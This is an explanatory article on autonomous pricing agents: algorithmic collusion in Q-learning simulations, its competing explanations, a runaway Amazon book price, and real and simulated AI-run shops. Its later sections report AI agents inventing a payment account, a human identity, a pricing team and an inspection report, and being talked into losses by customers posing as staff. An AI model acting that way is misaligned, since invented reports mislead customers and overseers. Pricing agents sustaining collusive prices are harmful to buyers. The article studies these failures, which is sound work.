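# What autonomous pricing agents reveal about oversight of AI acting in markets

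## What are pricing agents, and what counts as collusion?

A pricing agent is software that sets or changes a seller's prices without a person approving each change. Airlines, hotels and shops have used pricing algorithms for decades, according to *AI and collusion* (2026), a survey by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The software now uses more data and costs less, and some of it works out for itself how to price. That last change worries competition authorities because rival sellers might end up charging prices as high as a cartel's without anyone at the firms agreeing to anything. Economists call this algorithmic collusion. It matters for AI more widely because firms are beginning to give AI agents economic authority, meaning permission to bind their owners in the market by pricing, buying, selling, negotiating or paying.

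The simplest pricing agents follow a fixed rule that a person chose. With Amazon's Automate Pricing tool, for example, a seller can choose to match the lowest competing price or stay slightly above the offer that Amazon features for the product. The tool is free with a professional selling plan, and prices usually update in under 15 minutes, according to Amazon's *Automate pricing* page. A matching rule keeps matching the competing price until the seller changes the rule, whether or not this makes money.

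A learning algorithm is given a goal, usually profit, and learns how to price by trying prices and recording what they earn. Many petrol stations, for example, buy pricing software from outside vendors. *Algorithmic Competition* (2023), a background note from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists one such product, A2i Pricecast Fuel, among its examples of pricing algorithms. Researchers have mostly studied a simpler algorithm called Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each price in each situation. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) points out that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

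The newest kind is the LLM agent, which sets prices by querying a large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer built one for the experiments in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). In each round, their program sends the model a goal in ordinary English, the product's cost, the prices and sales from the last 100 rounds, and the model's own notes from the previous round. The model returns new notes and a price. The closest everyday example is airline tickets. Fish and colleagues report that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but such a tool is a pricing agent only if fares change without a person approving each one.

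It is hard to say how common this is. The Canadian Competition Bureau's *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025) reports that over 60 companies offer algorithmic pricing services in Canada. In surveys that the OECD collected, with data from 2015 to 2021, a substantial minority of firms used software to watch rivals' prices, but only a small proportion let software change their own prices automatically. Those surveys predate LLM agents, so the share is probably higher today.

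### A market with two sellers

Whether prices are "too high" depends on a benchmark, and the benchmarks are easiest to see in a small market that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used for their simulations and that Fish and colleagues borrowed. Two firms each sell one product, which costs 1 to make. In every round both name a price at the same moment. Buyers then choose between the two products and a third option, buying nothing, according to a formula called logit demand. A product with price p gets the weight

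w = e^((2 − p) / 0.25)

where 2 stands for the product's quality and 0.25 for how different the two products are in buyers' eyes. Buying nothing gets a weight of 1. Each seller's share of the buyers is its own weight divided by the sum of the three weights, and its profit is that share times (p − 1). If the 0.25 were smaller, the products would be closer substitutes and a small price difference would move more buyers.

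The competitive price, which economists call the one-round Nash price, is the one at which neither seller can earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. A seller that raises its price earns more on each sale but loses some buyers. In this market, the two effects balance when the seller's margin over cost equals 0.25 divided by the fraction of buyers it does not have. This happens when both sellers charge about 1.473. Each then has 47.1% of the buyers, a margin of 0.473 (0.25 divided by 0.529), and a profit of 0.223. The competitive price is above cost because the products differ, so a seller that charges slightly more than its rival keeps some of its customers.

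The monopoly price would maximise the sellers' joint profit if one owner controlled both. That owner would keep the sale when a buyer switched between its two products and lose it only when the buyer left the market. Its best margin is therefore 0.25 divided by the fraction of buyers who buy nothing, giving a price of about 1.925 and a profit of 0.337 per seller. At that price 27% of buyers buy nothing, compared with just under 6% at the competitive price of 1.473. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) gives the same two prices for this market. Any price above 1.473 is supracompetitive, whatever caused it.

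To compare results across markets, Calvano and colleagues use the profit gain, the share of the distance between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers capture:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. If both sellers charge 1.70, each earns 0.304 and the profit gain is about 0.71. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measure the same distance in prices, and on their index a price of 1.70 scores only 0.50, since it lies halfway between the competitive price of 1.473 and the monopoly price of 1.925. The scores differ because profit flattens out near the monopoly price, so the first half of the price rise produces most of the extra profit. Anyone comparing figures from different studies therefore needs to know which measure each study uses.

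### Why a price cut tempts, and what can stop it

When both sellers charge 1.925, a seller that cares only about the current round does best by cutting its price to about 1.66. It gives up a good part of its margin, but its share of the buyers rises from 36% to 62%, and its profit rises from 0.337 to about 0.41. The rival, still charging 1.925, sees its profit fall to 0.201, which is less than it would earn under ordinary competition.

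| Price of seller A | Price of seller B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 1.66 | 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.201 |
| 1.925 | 1.473 | 0.118 | 0.368 |

If one seller cuts its price to 1.66, the rival's best one-round reply is about 1.55, the best reply to that is about 1.51, and so on down towards 1.473, where undercutting no longer raises profit. Either seller would lose nearly half its profit by returning to 1.925 while the other stayed at 1.473, as the last row of the table shows.

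Repetition changes the sums. Let each seller follow a simple rule: charge 1.925 as long as the other does, and after any cut charge 1.473 for ever. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trace this "trigger strategy" to the economist James Friedman. Now write δ for the weight a seller puts on the next round's profit relative to this round's, so that 0 means it ignores the future and 1 means it values both rounds alike. Sticking to 1.925 is worth

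0.3375 / (1 − δ)

and cutting to 1.66 is worth one good round followed by competitive profit in all the others:

0.4117 + 0.2229 × δ / (1 − δ)

Sticking to the high price is worth at least as much as cutting it when δ is at least (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229), or about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at about 40 percent. Their simulated sellers had a δ of 0.95, at which sticking to the high price is worth about 6.75 and cutting it about 4.65, so a seller that understood the threat of retaliation would have no reason to cut its price.

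The punishment need not last forever. A single round at 1.473, followed by a return to 1.925, reduces the undercutter's profit by about 0.115, which outweighs the 0.074 it gained as long as δ is at least about 0.65. The other seller must also be willing to carry out the punishment. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, makes this a condition of any workable scheme, because no court will enforce the scheme for the firms. A return to 1.473 meets this condition because a seller that expects the other to charge 1.473 earns the most by charging 1.473 itself.

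Software makes the patience condition easy to meet. For a shop that reprices every 15 minutes, the next round comes so soon that δ is practically 1. Frequent interaction also lets algorithms punish a price cut more effectively, according to the Canadian discussion paper quoted in the OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025). The arithmetic shows that two sellers could hold a price of 1.925 if each sees the other's cuts, but not whether they would ever reach it. They could also settle on a different price, since a general result called the folk theorem, which Bichler and colleagues summarise, shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including the competitive price.

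### Agreement, threat or mistake

Harrington defines collusion as firms' use of strategies that reward a rival for keeping its price up and punish it for cutting. Collusion produces high prices, but high prices can have other causes. He observes that if firms persuaded a government to impose a minimum price, buyers would pay more even though the firms weren't colluding.

In explicit collusion, rivals communicate with one another and agree to restrain competition. Software may only carry out the agreement. Two online sellers of posters in Britain agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's marketplace and used pricing software to carry out the deal. In 2016 the CMA treated it as an ordinary cartel. In tacit collusion, sellers reach the same prices without communicating, because each expects rivals to respond if it cuts its price. The two sellers at 1.925 would be an example if they had arrived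 there only by watching each other's prices.

Autonomous algorithmic collusion is a broader label because it does not require a threat. Fish and colleagues use a definition that Abada, Harrington and two co-authors proposed in 2024, under which learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes without anyone having designed them to. An earlier article by Harrington describes a scenario that fits this definition. Two managers, each unaware of what the other is doing, install learning software that neither understands. Profits dip at first, then prices and profits rise, and both managers decide to keep the program. Bichler and colleagues classify algorithmic collusion as tacit collusion, which seems right only when prices stay high because a response from rivals is expected.

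Prices can also stay high without any threat or strategy towards the rival. Calvano and colleagues mention "collusion by mistake", which can arise when a revenue management program estimates demand while ignoring competitors. In the two-seller market, a seller that alone raises its price from 1.473 to 1.70 loses 44% of its sales, but if both sellers happen to make the same increase together, each loses only 8%. A program that tracks only its own price and sales will infer from the joint increase that demand barely responds to price, and will keep its price high. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can sustain a high price through what it calls naive collusion, with no punishment at all, so a test designed to find punishment would miss it.

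Firms may have little reason to drop software that makes such mistakes. Two sellers stuck at 1.70 by mistake each earn 0.304 instead of 0.223, so a manager who compares profits before and after has reason to be pleased. Calvano and colleagues argue that programs which grossly fail to optimise would hardly become an antitrust concern, but the profit a seller misses by not cutting its price can be tiny. In simulations of a two-seller market with logit demand, Frick (2026) found in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that learned punishments made one-round price cuts unprofitable in 36% of runs. Where punishments did not support the high prices, a cut would typically have gained a seller only hundredths of a percent.

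No one has settled when fixed pricing rules count as collusion. Suppose one seller's software immediately matches any price cut. If a rival cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66, both sellers end up at 1.66 and the rival's profit falls from 0.337 to about 0.29. The cut is therefore unprofitable even for a seller that cares only about immediate profit. The OECD note cites theoretical work on this effect and describes it as raising prices "even in the absence of collusion". Under Harrington's definition, the answer would depend largely on whether both sellers had adopted such a rule.

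The causes behave differently when conditions change. Algorithms without memory can drift to high prices together if they all update at the same moment, but *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that this "spurious" collusion is very sensitive to timing and therefore unlikely in many markets. Collusion based on reward and punishment holds up much better under uneven timing, provided each algorithm can react to its rival's current price. The difference matters legally because the law generally forbids agreements between rivals, but not high prices set without one. It also matters for supervision, since a ban on talking to rivals doesn't prevent threats made through prices, and removing those threats won't help if an agent has misjudged its customers.

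## Why do simple learning algorithms end up charging high prices in simulations?

Economists have mostly used simulated Q-learning programs to test whether software that starts with no knowledge of a market would learn to charge high prices. These programs learn slowly but are simple enough to analyze. In many of the simulations, prices end up well above the competitive level, partly because the programs learn to punish price cuts and partly because they learn badly. Researchers disagree about how much each cause contributes.

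### How Q-learning picks a price

A Q-learning program keeps its estimates of long-run value in a table, with a row for each situation it might face and a column for each price it might charge. After every round the program corrects a single cell, the one for the price it has just charged:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, p′)]

Here s is the situation the seller was in, p is the price it charged, π is the profit it earned and s′ is the situation it faces next. The term max Q(s′, p′) is the highest value in the row for the new situation, and serves as the estimate of all the seller's profit from then on. As before, δ is the weight on the next round. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest evidence.

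The numbers are easiest to follow in the simplified two-seller market in *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), where each seller can charge only 1.473 or 1.925. Profits are unchanged. Each seller earns 0.3375 if both charge the high price and 0.2229 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 0.3679 and the more expensive one earns 0.1180. In this example, δ is 0.95 and α is 0.15. At the start, the program fills each cell with the value of charging that price forever against a rival that prices at random, which is 4.555 for the high price and 5.908 for the low one.

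Suppose both sellers charged 1.925 in the last round and, by chance, both do so again. The bracket in the formula is then 0.3375 + 0.95 × 5.908, or 5.950. The cell for the high price rises from 4.555 to 0.85 × 4.555 + 0.15 × 5.950, or 4.764, which is still below the low price's 5.908. If nothing else in the table changed, the high price would need 22 such updates to overtake the low one. If the rival charged the low price instead, the bracket would be only 5.731, and repeating that update would never raise the high price's value above the low price's.

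A program that always chose the price with the highest estimate might therefore never learn how profitable it is when all sellers charge a high price. To avoid this, Q-learning programs pick some prices at random, often at first and less often over time.

### What two copies learned

Calvano and colleagues gave each program 15 prices, evenly spaced from about 1.43, just below the competitive price, to 1.97, just above the monopoly price. A situation was the pair of prices charged in the previous round, so there were 225 situations and each program's table had 3,375 cells. In the setting they examined most closely, the chance that a program chose its price at random after t rounds was e^(−0.000004t), which is 100% at the start, 67% after 100,000 rounds and about 2% after a million.

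Each session ran until neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. This took from about 400,000 to several million rounds, depending on how much the programs experimented. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination, and 85% in the main setting. Both programs settled on the same constant price in 28% of sessions and on constant but different prices in 37%. In the rest, prices cycled.

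To find out why neither seller undercut the other, the researchers waited until learning had finished and then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. In sessions where both programs had settled at 1.78, if one cut to 1.74, both charged about 1.55 on average in the next round. If prices were merely drifting back to their earlier level, they would not be expected to fall further first. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The episode cost the undercutting seller 3–4% of its discounted profit, and across all sessions the cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

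The permanent price war of Friedman's trigger strategy never appeared in the simulations. Calvano and colleagues explain that the algorithms' random experiments would soon have set off such a war, so only temporary punishments could survive the learning phase.

The profit gain shrank in simulations without the conditions that make threats effective. It fell to 16% when δ was 0.35, so that future losses counted for little, and was also small when the programs could not remember the last round's prices. A gain of up to 12% could arise simply because the grid did not contain the exact competitive price, so little was left to explain. Adding competitors weakened the effect but did not remove it. The average profit gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When a seller entered and left at random, the gain dropped below 60% and a sizable share of price cuts became profitable.

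Real sellers seldom change their prices at the same instant, and in Klein's *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2018), two programs took turns setting prices. They sold an identical product that cost nothing to make, and the cheaper seller served the whole market. The programs chose from seven prices between 0 and 1, and the monopoly price was 0.5. Each program based its choice only on its rival's current price. Because each price lasted two rounds, each learning update combined the profit from those two rounds with the estimated value of future profits.

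After 500,000 rounds, 667 of 1,000 runs had profits above the competitive benchmark and had reached an equilibrium, meaning that neither program could gain by changing its strategy alone. In 241 of those 667 runs, the price was exactly 0.5. When Klein forced a price cut in those 241, prices spiralled down for several rounds and then jumped back to 0.5.

With 25 possible prices instead of seven, almost no run reached an equilibrium. Prices fell in small steps until one program jumped back up, and the undercutting began again. In each run, the same program always made the costly jump while its rival profited from it. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but the high prices depended on one program repeatedly raising its price because it had failed to find a more profitable strategy.

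### Collusion or failure to learn?

Den Boer and colleagues argue that much of what looks like collusion in Q-learning is of this second kind. With only two prices, they could check every possible pair of strategies. Two of the equilibria they found include a punishment. One is the permanent price war, and the other is "win-stay, lose-shift", in which a seller charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last round and the low price otherwise. In 1,000 simulations, 41% of runs ended with both programs playing win-stay, lose-shift and 2.4% with both using the threat of a permanent price war. About 53% ended in no equilibrium at all. Yet both sellers were charging the high price about 75% of the time, so punishment equilibria could not account for all of the high pricing.

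They also doubt the forced price cut as a test. Suppose seller A never reacts when seller B undercuts it, but charges the low price for one more round after making a cut itself. B answers any cut by A with one low-price round. If A is forced to cut, both charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one, which looks like a textbook punishment. But B could undercut A in every round and earn 0.3679 instead of 0.3375, because A would never respond. Only A faces a threat, so the pair isn't in equilibrium.

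This shows that a forced cut is weak evidence on its own, but Calvano and colleagues also calculated each program's best possible reply to the other's final strategy. In half of the sessions in their main setting, both programs were already playing that reply, with an average profit gain of 85%. That is hard to explain without punishment, because cutting such high prices would otherwise be profitable. In the other half, the programs were on average very close to a best reply. This is weaker evidence of punishment, because in Frick's simulations high prices survived without effective punishment when the missed profit was tiny.

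Den Boer and colleagues object more strongly to how long learning takes. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, profits after round 165 make up less than 0.1% of the value a firm places on all its future profits. The programs choose prices at random in all but about one of those 165 rounds. In one typical setting, learning took 850,000 rounds on average, which is 24 years for a shop that reprices every 15 minutes. Early profits exceed the competitive level only because most of the 15 available prices are above the competitive price. Two sellers choosing from these prices at random earn 0.280 each, compared with 0.223 under competition. They would earn 0.172 each if the list were centred on the competitive price.

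A δ closer to 1 makes the distant future matter more, and such a value is realistic when prices change quickly. But in the two-price market, the share of runs that reached a punishment equilibrium fell towards zero as δ approached 1, because the estimates had to rise further before experimentation ended.

Calvano and colleagues concede that learning is slow but reply that a firm could train its software in a simulator first. To test how much of the training would carry over, they paired programs that had finished learning with new rivals. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned was specific to its old rival. The gain then recovered to a somewhat lower level than before, in less than a tenth of the original time. They also say that financial markets can fit millions of rounds into days or hours. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by Eschenbaum, Mellgren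 and Zahn in which collusion broke down when algorithms moved from the training environment to the market.

The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the simulated firms are committed to the same algorithm, with the same settings and the same prices, starting at the same moment. It argues that this much synchronisation suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement. It also reports that the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried outperformed Q-learning, which gives a firm a reason to abandon the shared software. Calvano and colleagues did vary the learning settings between the two programs, but they leave competition between different kinds of algorithm to future research. Two firms might also run the same program because they bought it from the same vendor, so identical software does not by itself prove an agreement.

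Abada and Lambin simulated Q-learning in a market modelled on energy storage, where firms buy, hold and sell an inventory, and again found prices above the competitive level. They suggest that such "seemingly collusive" results come partly from programs that stop experimenting too soon. A program that has seldom tried undercutting its rivals has poor evidence about whether undercutting is profitable.

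Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, accept that spurious collusion exists, even in markets where real collusion is impossible, and relate it to how, and how much, the programs explore. Their earlier results suggest that lack of exploration doesn't explain everything, because sessions with more experimentation reached equilibrium more often and tended to have slightly higher profits. But den Boer and colleagues cite a study by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov in which more sophisticated algorithms moved to competitive prices. Q-learning programs can clearly learn to punish price cuts, but it is doubtful that a firm would choose one or wait long enough to profit from it.

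### High prices with no punishment at all

Some learning algorithms reach high prices even though they keep no record of what the rival did and so could not punish it. This can occur when sellers' price experiments happen to coincide. In work by Hansen, Misra and Pai that Klein summarises, each seller uses an algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound), which estimates the profit from each price, adds a bonus for prices it has tried less often, and charges the price with the highest total. If demand is not very noisy, two such algorithms get nearly the same results and begin to try the same prices at the same time.

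In the two-price market, when the sellers experiment independently, the high price earns 0.228 on average and the low price 0.295, so both learn to charge the low one. When they always test the same price together, the high price earns 0.3375 and the low price 0.2229. Each program then learns to charge the high price, because it has no data on what it would earn by undercutting the other. The effect may be fragile. Klein notes that a similar result for another simple learning rule disappeared after minor changes to the payoffs. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that most standard learners selling identical products reached competitive prices, though two UCB programs facing each other stayed near the price ceiling.

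Banchio and Mantegazza study how the estimates of two programs can become coupled, so that they rise and fall together. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, describes their result as seemingly collusive prices that arise from the structure of the learning rule. A small calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose two Q-learning programs have no memory, make no random experiments, and start from the values used earlier, 4.555 for the high price and 5.908 for the low one. Both charge the low price and earn 0.2229 a round, which is less than the starting estimate implies, so the estimate for the low price falls towards 4.458. The estimate for the high price stays at 4.555 because neither program is using that price. After about 360 rounds, the estimate for the low price drops below 4.555, and both programs switch in the same round to the high price of 1.925. They stay at that price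 and earn 0.3375 each a round.

Random experiments can stop both sellers from charging the high price, since a seller that tries the low price alone earns more and may eventually prefer it. Its rival's profit then collapses, the rival also cuts its price, and prices can start to rise again.

The coupling depends on the program correcting its estimate only for the price it charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested programs that also calculate what every other price would have earned in the same round. Den Boer and colleagues report that this change led to competitive prices instead of high ones. In the example, such a program would calculate that 1.925 would have earned only 0.118 against a rival charging 1.473. It would lower its estimate for 1.925 too, so that estimate would never overtake the one for the low price. The calculation requires the rival's price and a model of demand, which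 a real seller may not have.

In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) reply that the programs of Asker and his co-authors explore differently from earlier ones. Calvano and colleagues maintain that programs that update one price at a time do learn genuine collusion when they explore randomly rather than mechanically.

Better learning doesn't guarantee low prices either, as *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) showed. One seller in the paper uses a "no-swap-regret" algorithm, which in the long run leaves no gain from consistently replacing one of its prices with another. If both sellers used such algorithms, prices would end up competitive, according to work by Jason Hartline and two students described in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*. But here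 the other seller picks its price at random using fixed probabilities and never reacts to anything, so it cannot threaten anyone.

In a simple example, two sellers offer an identical product that costs nothing to make, and buyers will pay up to 1 and choose the cheaper seller. Ordinary competition would push the price to about 0. Suppose instead that seller B charges 1 in 37% of rounds and otherwise draws lower prices, so that the chance of B charging p or more is 0.37/p for any p between 0.37 and 1. If seller A charges any price p in that range, it makes a sale with probability 0.37/p and so earns 0.37 on average. If B tilts its probabilities slightly to make the top of the range A's best choice, A learns to charge just under 1. B undercuts A in the 63% of rounds when it charges less than 1 and also earns about 0.37, so buyers pay about 0.74 on average.

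Neither seller has a reason to change. A is already doing as well as it can against B's prices, and B has picked the probabilities that earn it the most from a seller that learns as A does. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that strategies without explicit threats can form an equilibrium with near-monopoly prices, and suggest widening the definition of algorithmic collusion to include them. Hartline disagrees, telling Quanta Magazine that collusion is "a two-way thing", so a single player must be able to refuse it. He would allow only no-swap-regret algorithms. This rule would exclude B's algorithm, and an auditor might be able to check compliance from the outside. Aaron Roth, a co-author of the paper, points out that a seller may have regret just because it is "kind of dumb", which the law has not historically forbidden.

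### Both causes in one model

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found both punishment and poor learning in the same simulated financial market. Their traders used reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. A trader who knows something about an asset's value can profit by buying or selling, but large trades move the price and leave less profit for others with the same information. These traders can therefore keep their joint profits up by trading less, just as shops can by keeping prices high.

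*‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that in one version, the programs traded cautiously until a large enough price swing triggered aggressive trading. The aggressive trading works as a punishment even though no trader can see who stopped trading cautiously, because heavy trading by any of them shows up in the market price.

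In the other version, the programs gave up on risky trades after bad results and kept avoiding them even when those trades would have earned more. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity". Rogelberg quotes Dou as saying the programs "just believed sub-optimal trading behavior as optimal". Such a mistake can last because of how Q-learning updates its estimates. If bad luck makes the estimate for a large trade too low, the program stops making that trade and so stops correcting the estimate. An estimate that is too high gets corrected, because the program keeps making the trade and the disappointing results lower the estimate. When every trader makes the same error, they all avoid large trades, and they all profit as a result.

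The two versions need different remedies. In the first, a rule that stopped programs from reacting to price swings would remove the trigger for punishment. The second has no such trigger, so the traders would keep avoiding large trades until something made them try those trades again.

Remedies for pricing software run into the same difficulty, because preventing one kind of collusion may encourage another. Klein observes that programs in his model could not collude if a rule barred them from considering competitors' prices. But ignoring competitors can lead programs to collude by mistake, so the rule could encourage that. He also notes that making his sellers reprice simultaneously would prevent collusion. But simultaneous repricing is what allows programs without memory to drift towards higher prices together. Requiring more experimentation might prevent that drift, but in the simulations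 of Calvano and colleagues it also gave programs more chances to learn how to punish.

A regulator with access to the software could find out which problem it faces before choosing a remedy. It could force each seller in turn to cut its price, which would expose the one-sided threats that den Boer and colleagues constructed. It could also calculate whether either seller would earn more by changing its strategy. If a lasting price cut would raise a seller's profit but its program never makes one, the program has failed to learn.

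## When do pricing agents behave erratically instead?

A pricing program that learns badly can lose its owner money as easily as it can keep prices high. Pricing agents have pushed prices to absurd levels, run long unprofitable experiments and sold stock for less than it cost. Unlike collusion, most of these failures hurt the owner more than the customers, with some important exceptions.

### Two rules and a book about flies

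In 2011 a member of Michael Eisen's biology lab went to Amazon to buy another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. As Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the site listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Both new copies cost more the next day, so Eisen began recording the prices.

Once a day the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. A few hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. When profnath charged $1,730,046, bordeebook therefore charged $2,198,177. The next day profnath charged 0.9983 times that, or $2,194,440, which was 26.8% more than the day before. After n days, profnath's price is

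starting price × (0.9983 × 1.270589)^n = starting price × 1.2684^n

Because 1.2684 is greater than 1, the price grows without limit, whatever it was at the start. Here it doubled about every three days. If the product of the two multipliers were below 1, the price would shrink towards zero instead. For example, two sellers who each charged 0.9983 times the other's price would halve it in about 200 days.

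Each rule made some sense on its own. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a markup. Neither rule had an upper limit or depended on what a buyer would pay. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. At 26.8% a day, a price takes about seven weeks to rise from $106.23 to the peak, so the sellers may have left their software unattended for that long.

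These prices were above the competitive level, but nobody profited from them. In the two-seller market described earlier, sellers whose prices are too high for anyone to buy earn nothing, which corresponds to a profit gain of about −1.9. A supervisor who looked only at prices would group this case with cartels.

Pricing rules that undercut each other can also produce price cycles like those of Klein's programs, in which one seller repeatedly loses profit by being the first to return to a high price.

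### Too much experiment, or too little

Learning algorithms have to try bad prices to find out that they are bad. Suppose a Q-learning seller picks at random from the 15 prices that Calvano and colleagues used, while its rival charges the competitive price of 1.473. The random seller earns 0.177 a round on average, about a fifth less than the 0.223 it would earn by also charging 1.473. The rival's profit rises to 0.302. In the simulations, experimentation lasted hundreds of thousands of rounds, though it reduced profits less because both sellers were experimenting at once.

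A program that has stopped experimenting is predictable, so a rival can exploit it. Fish and colleagues list this weakness, along with the long training Q-learning needs, among the reasons to doubt that it would collude in practice. The seller in den Boer and colleagues' example, which never answers a price cut, is an easy target. Simple rules have the same weakness. Eisen could predict both sellers' prices to five significant digits, and he and the people he talked to soon began thinking about ways to exploit this.

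Language models need no such training, but early ones failed in other ways. In the first experiments by Fish and colleagues, in 2023, GPT-4 once entered the letter C as its price and once wrote a made-up error message in its notes. When they tested four models as the only seller in a market, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three runs, while GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 never did. OpenAI's later o3-mini explored too little in a purchasing task, despite instructions to explore extensively. It concluded after seven attempts that it had found the best result, and finished with 18% of the achievable score.

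### Losing the thread

Running a shop takes thousands of small decisions, and an early mistake can distort later ones. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested this with a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500, paid $2 a day, ordered stock by email and set prices. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task, but it sold nothing in its worst run.

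One of its runs broke down after about 18 simulated days. The agent treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It wrote to an executive team that did not exist and announced that the business was closing. When its account was still charged the $2 fee, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when such breakdowns happened and when a model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

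### Project Vend

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, the safety-testing firm behind Vending-Bench, had an agent run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge and some baskets, with an iPad for checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, ran it for about a month. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack and change prices at the checkout. It could also email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves and played the part of its wholesalers.

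Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for harmful items, but its pricing was poor. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of the cubes and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

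Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods. When someone pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense if they were 99% of the customers, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. From March 31 to April 1 it claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie. The shop lost money over the month. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too quick to agree to requests.

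The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with better tools. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's follow-up report, says the agent could always see what it had paid for each item and could collect payment before ordering. It also had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

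Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Anthropic changed the model, tools, instructions and staffing over the same period, and its employees grew tired of asking for deals, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from a better model.

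Reporters at the Wall Street Journal later tested the system in their newsroom. The agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke, according to Futurism.

### Seven machines and a one-dollar truck

Similar problems occurred at other offices. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven real vending machines at AI and technology companies, run by agents based on six different models. By August 2025 the machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods, but none had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

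In the most expensive episode, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 declared a "Happy Hour" with everything at $1 and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It sold another customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The agent estimated that the orders would cost about $493,000 to fill, against $40 of revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

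Other agents invented facts to satisfy whoever was asking. When asked who made sure its prices were fair, one agent based on OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b model made up a four-person pricing team, and it supplied their names when pressed. It also made up a safety inspection report with findings. In another case, a customer copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and got an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out because a person had to approve every purchase.

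Many of the customers worked in AI and tried to trick the agents, often several times a day, so an ordinary shop would probably see fewer such losses. But a shop open to the public would attract people who meant to keep the MacBooks.

### How much better are current models?

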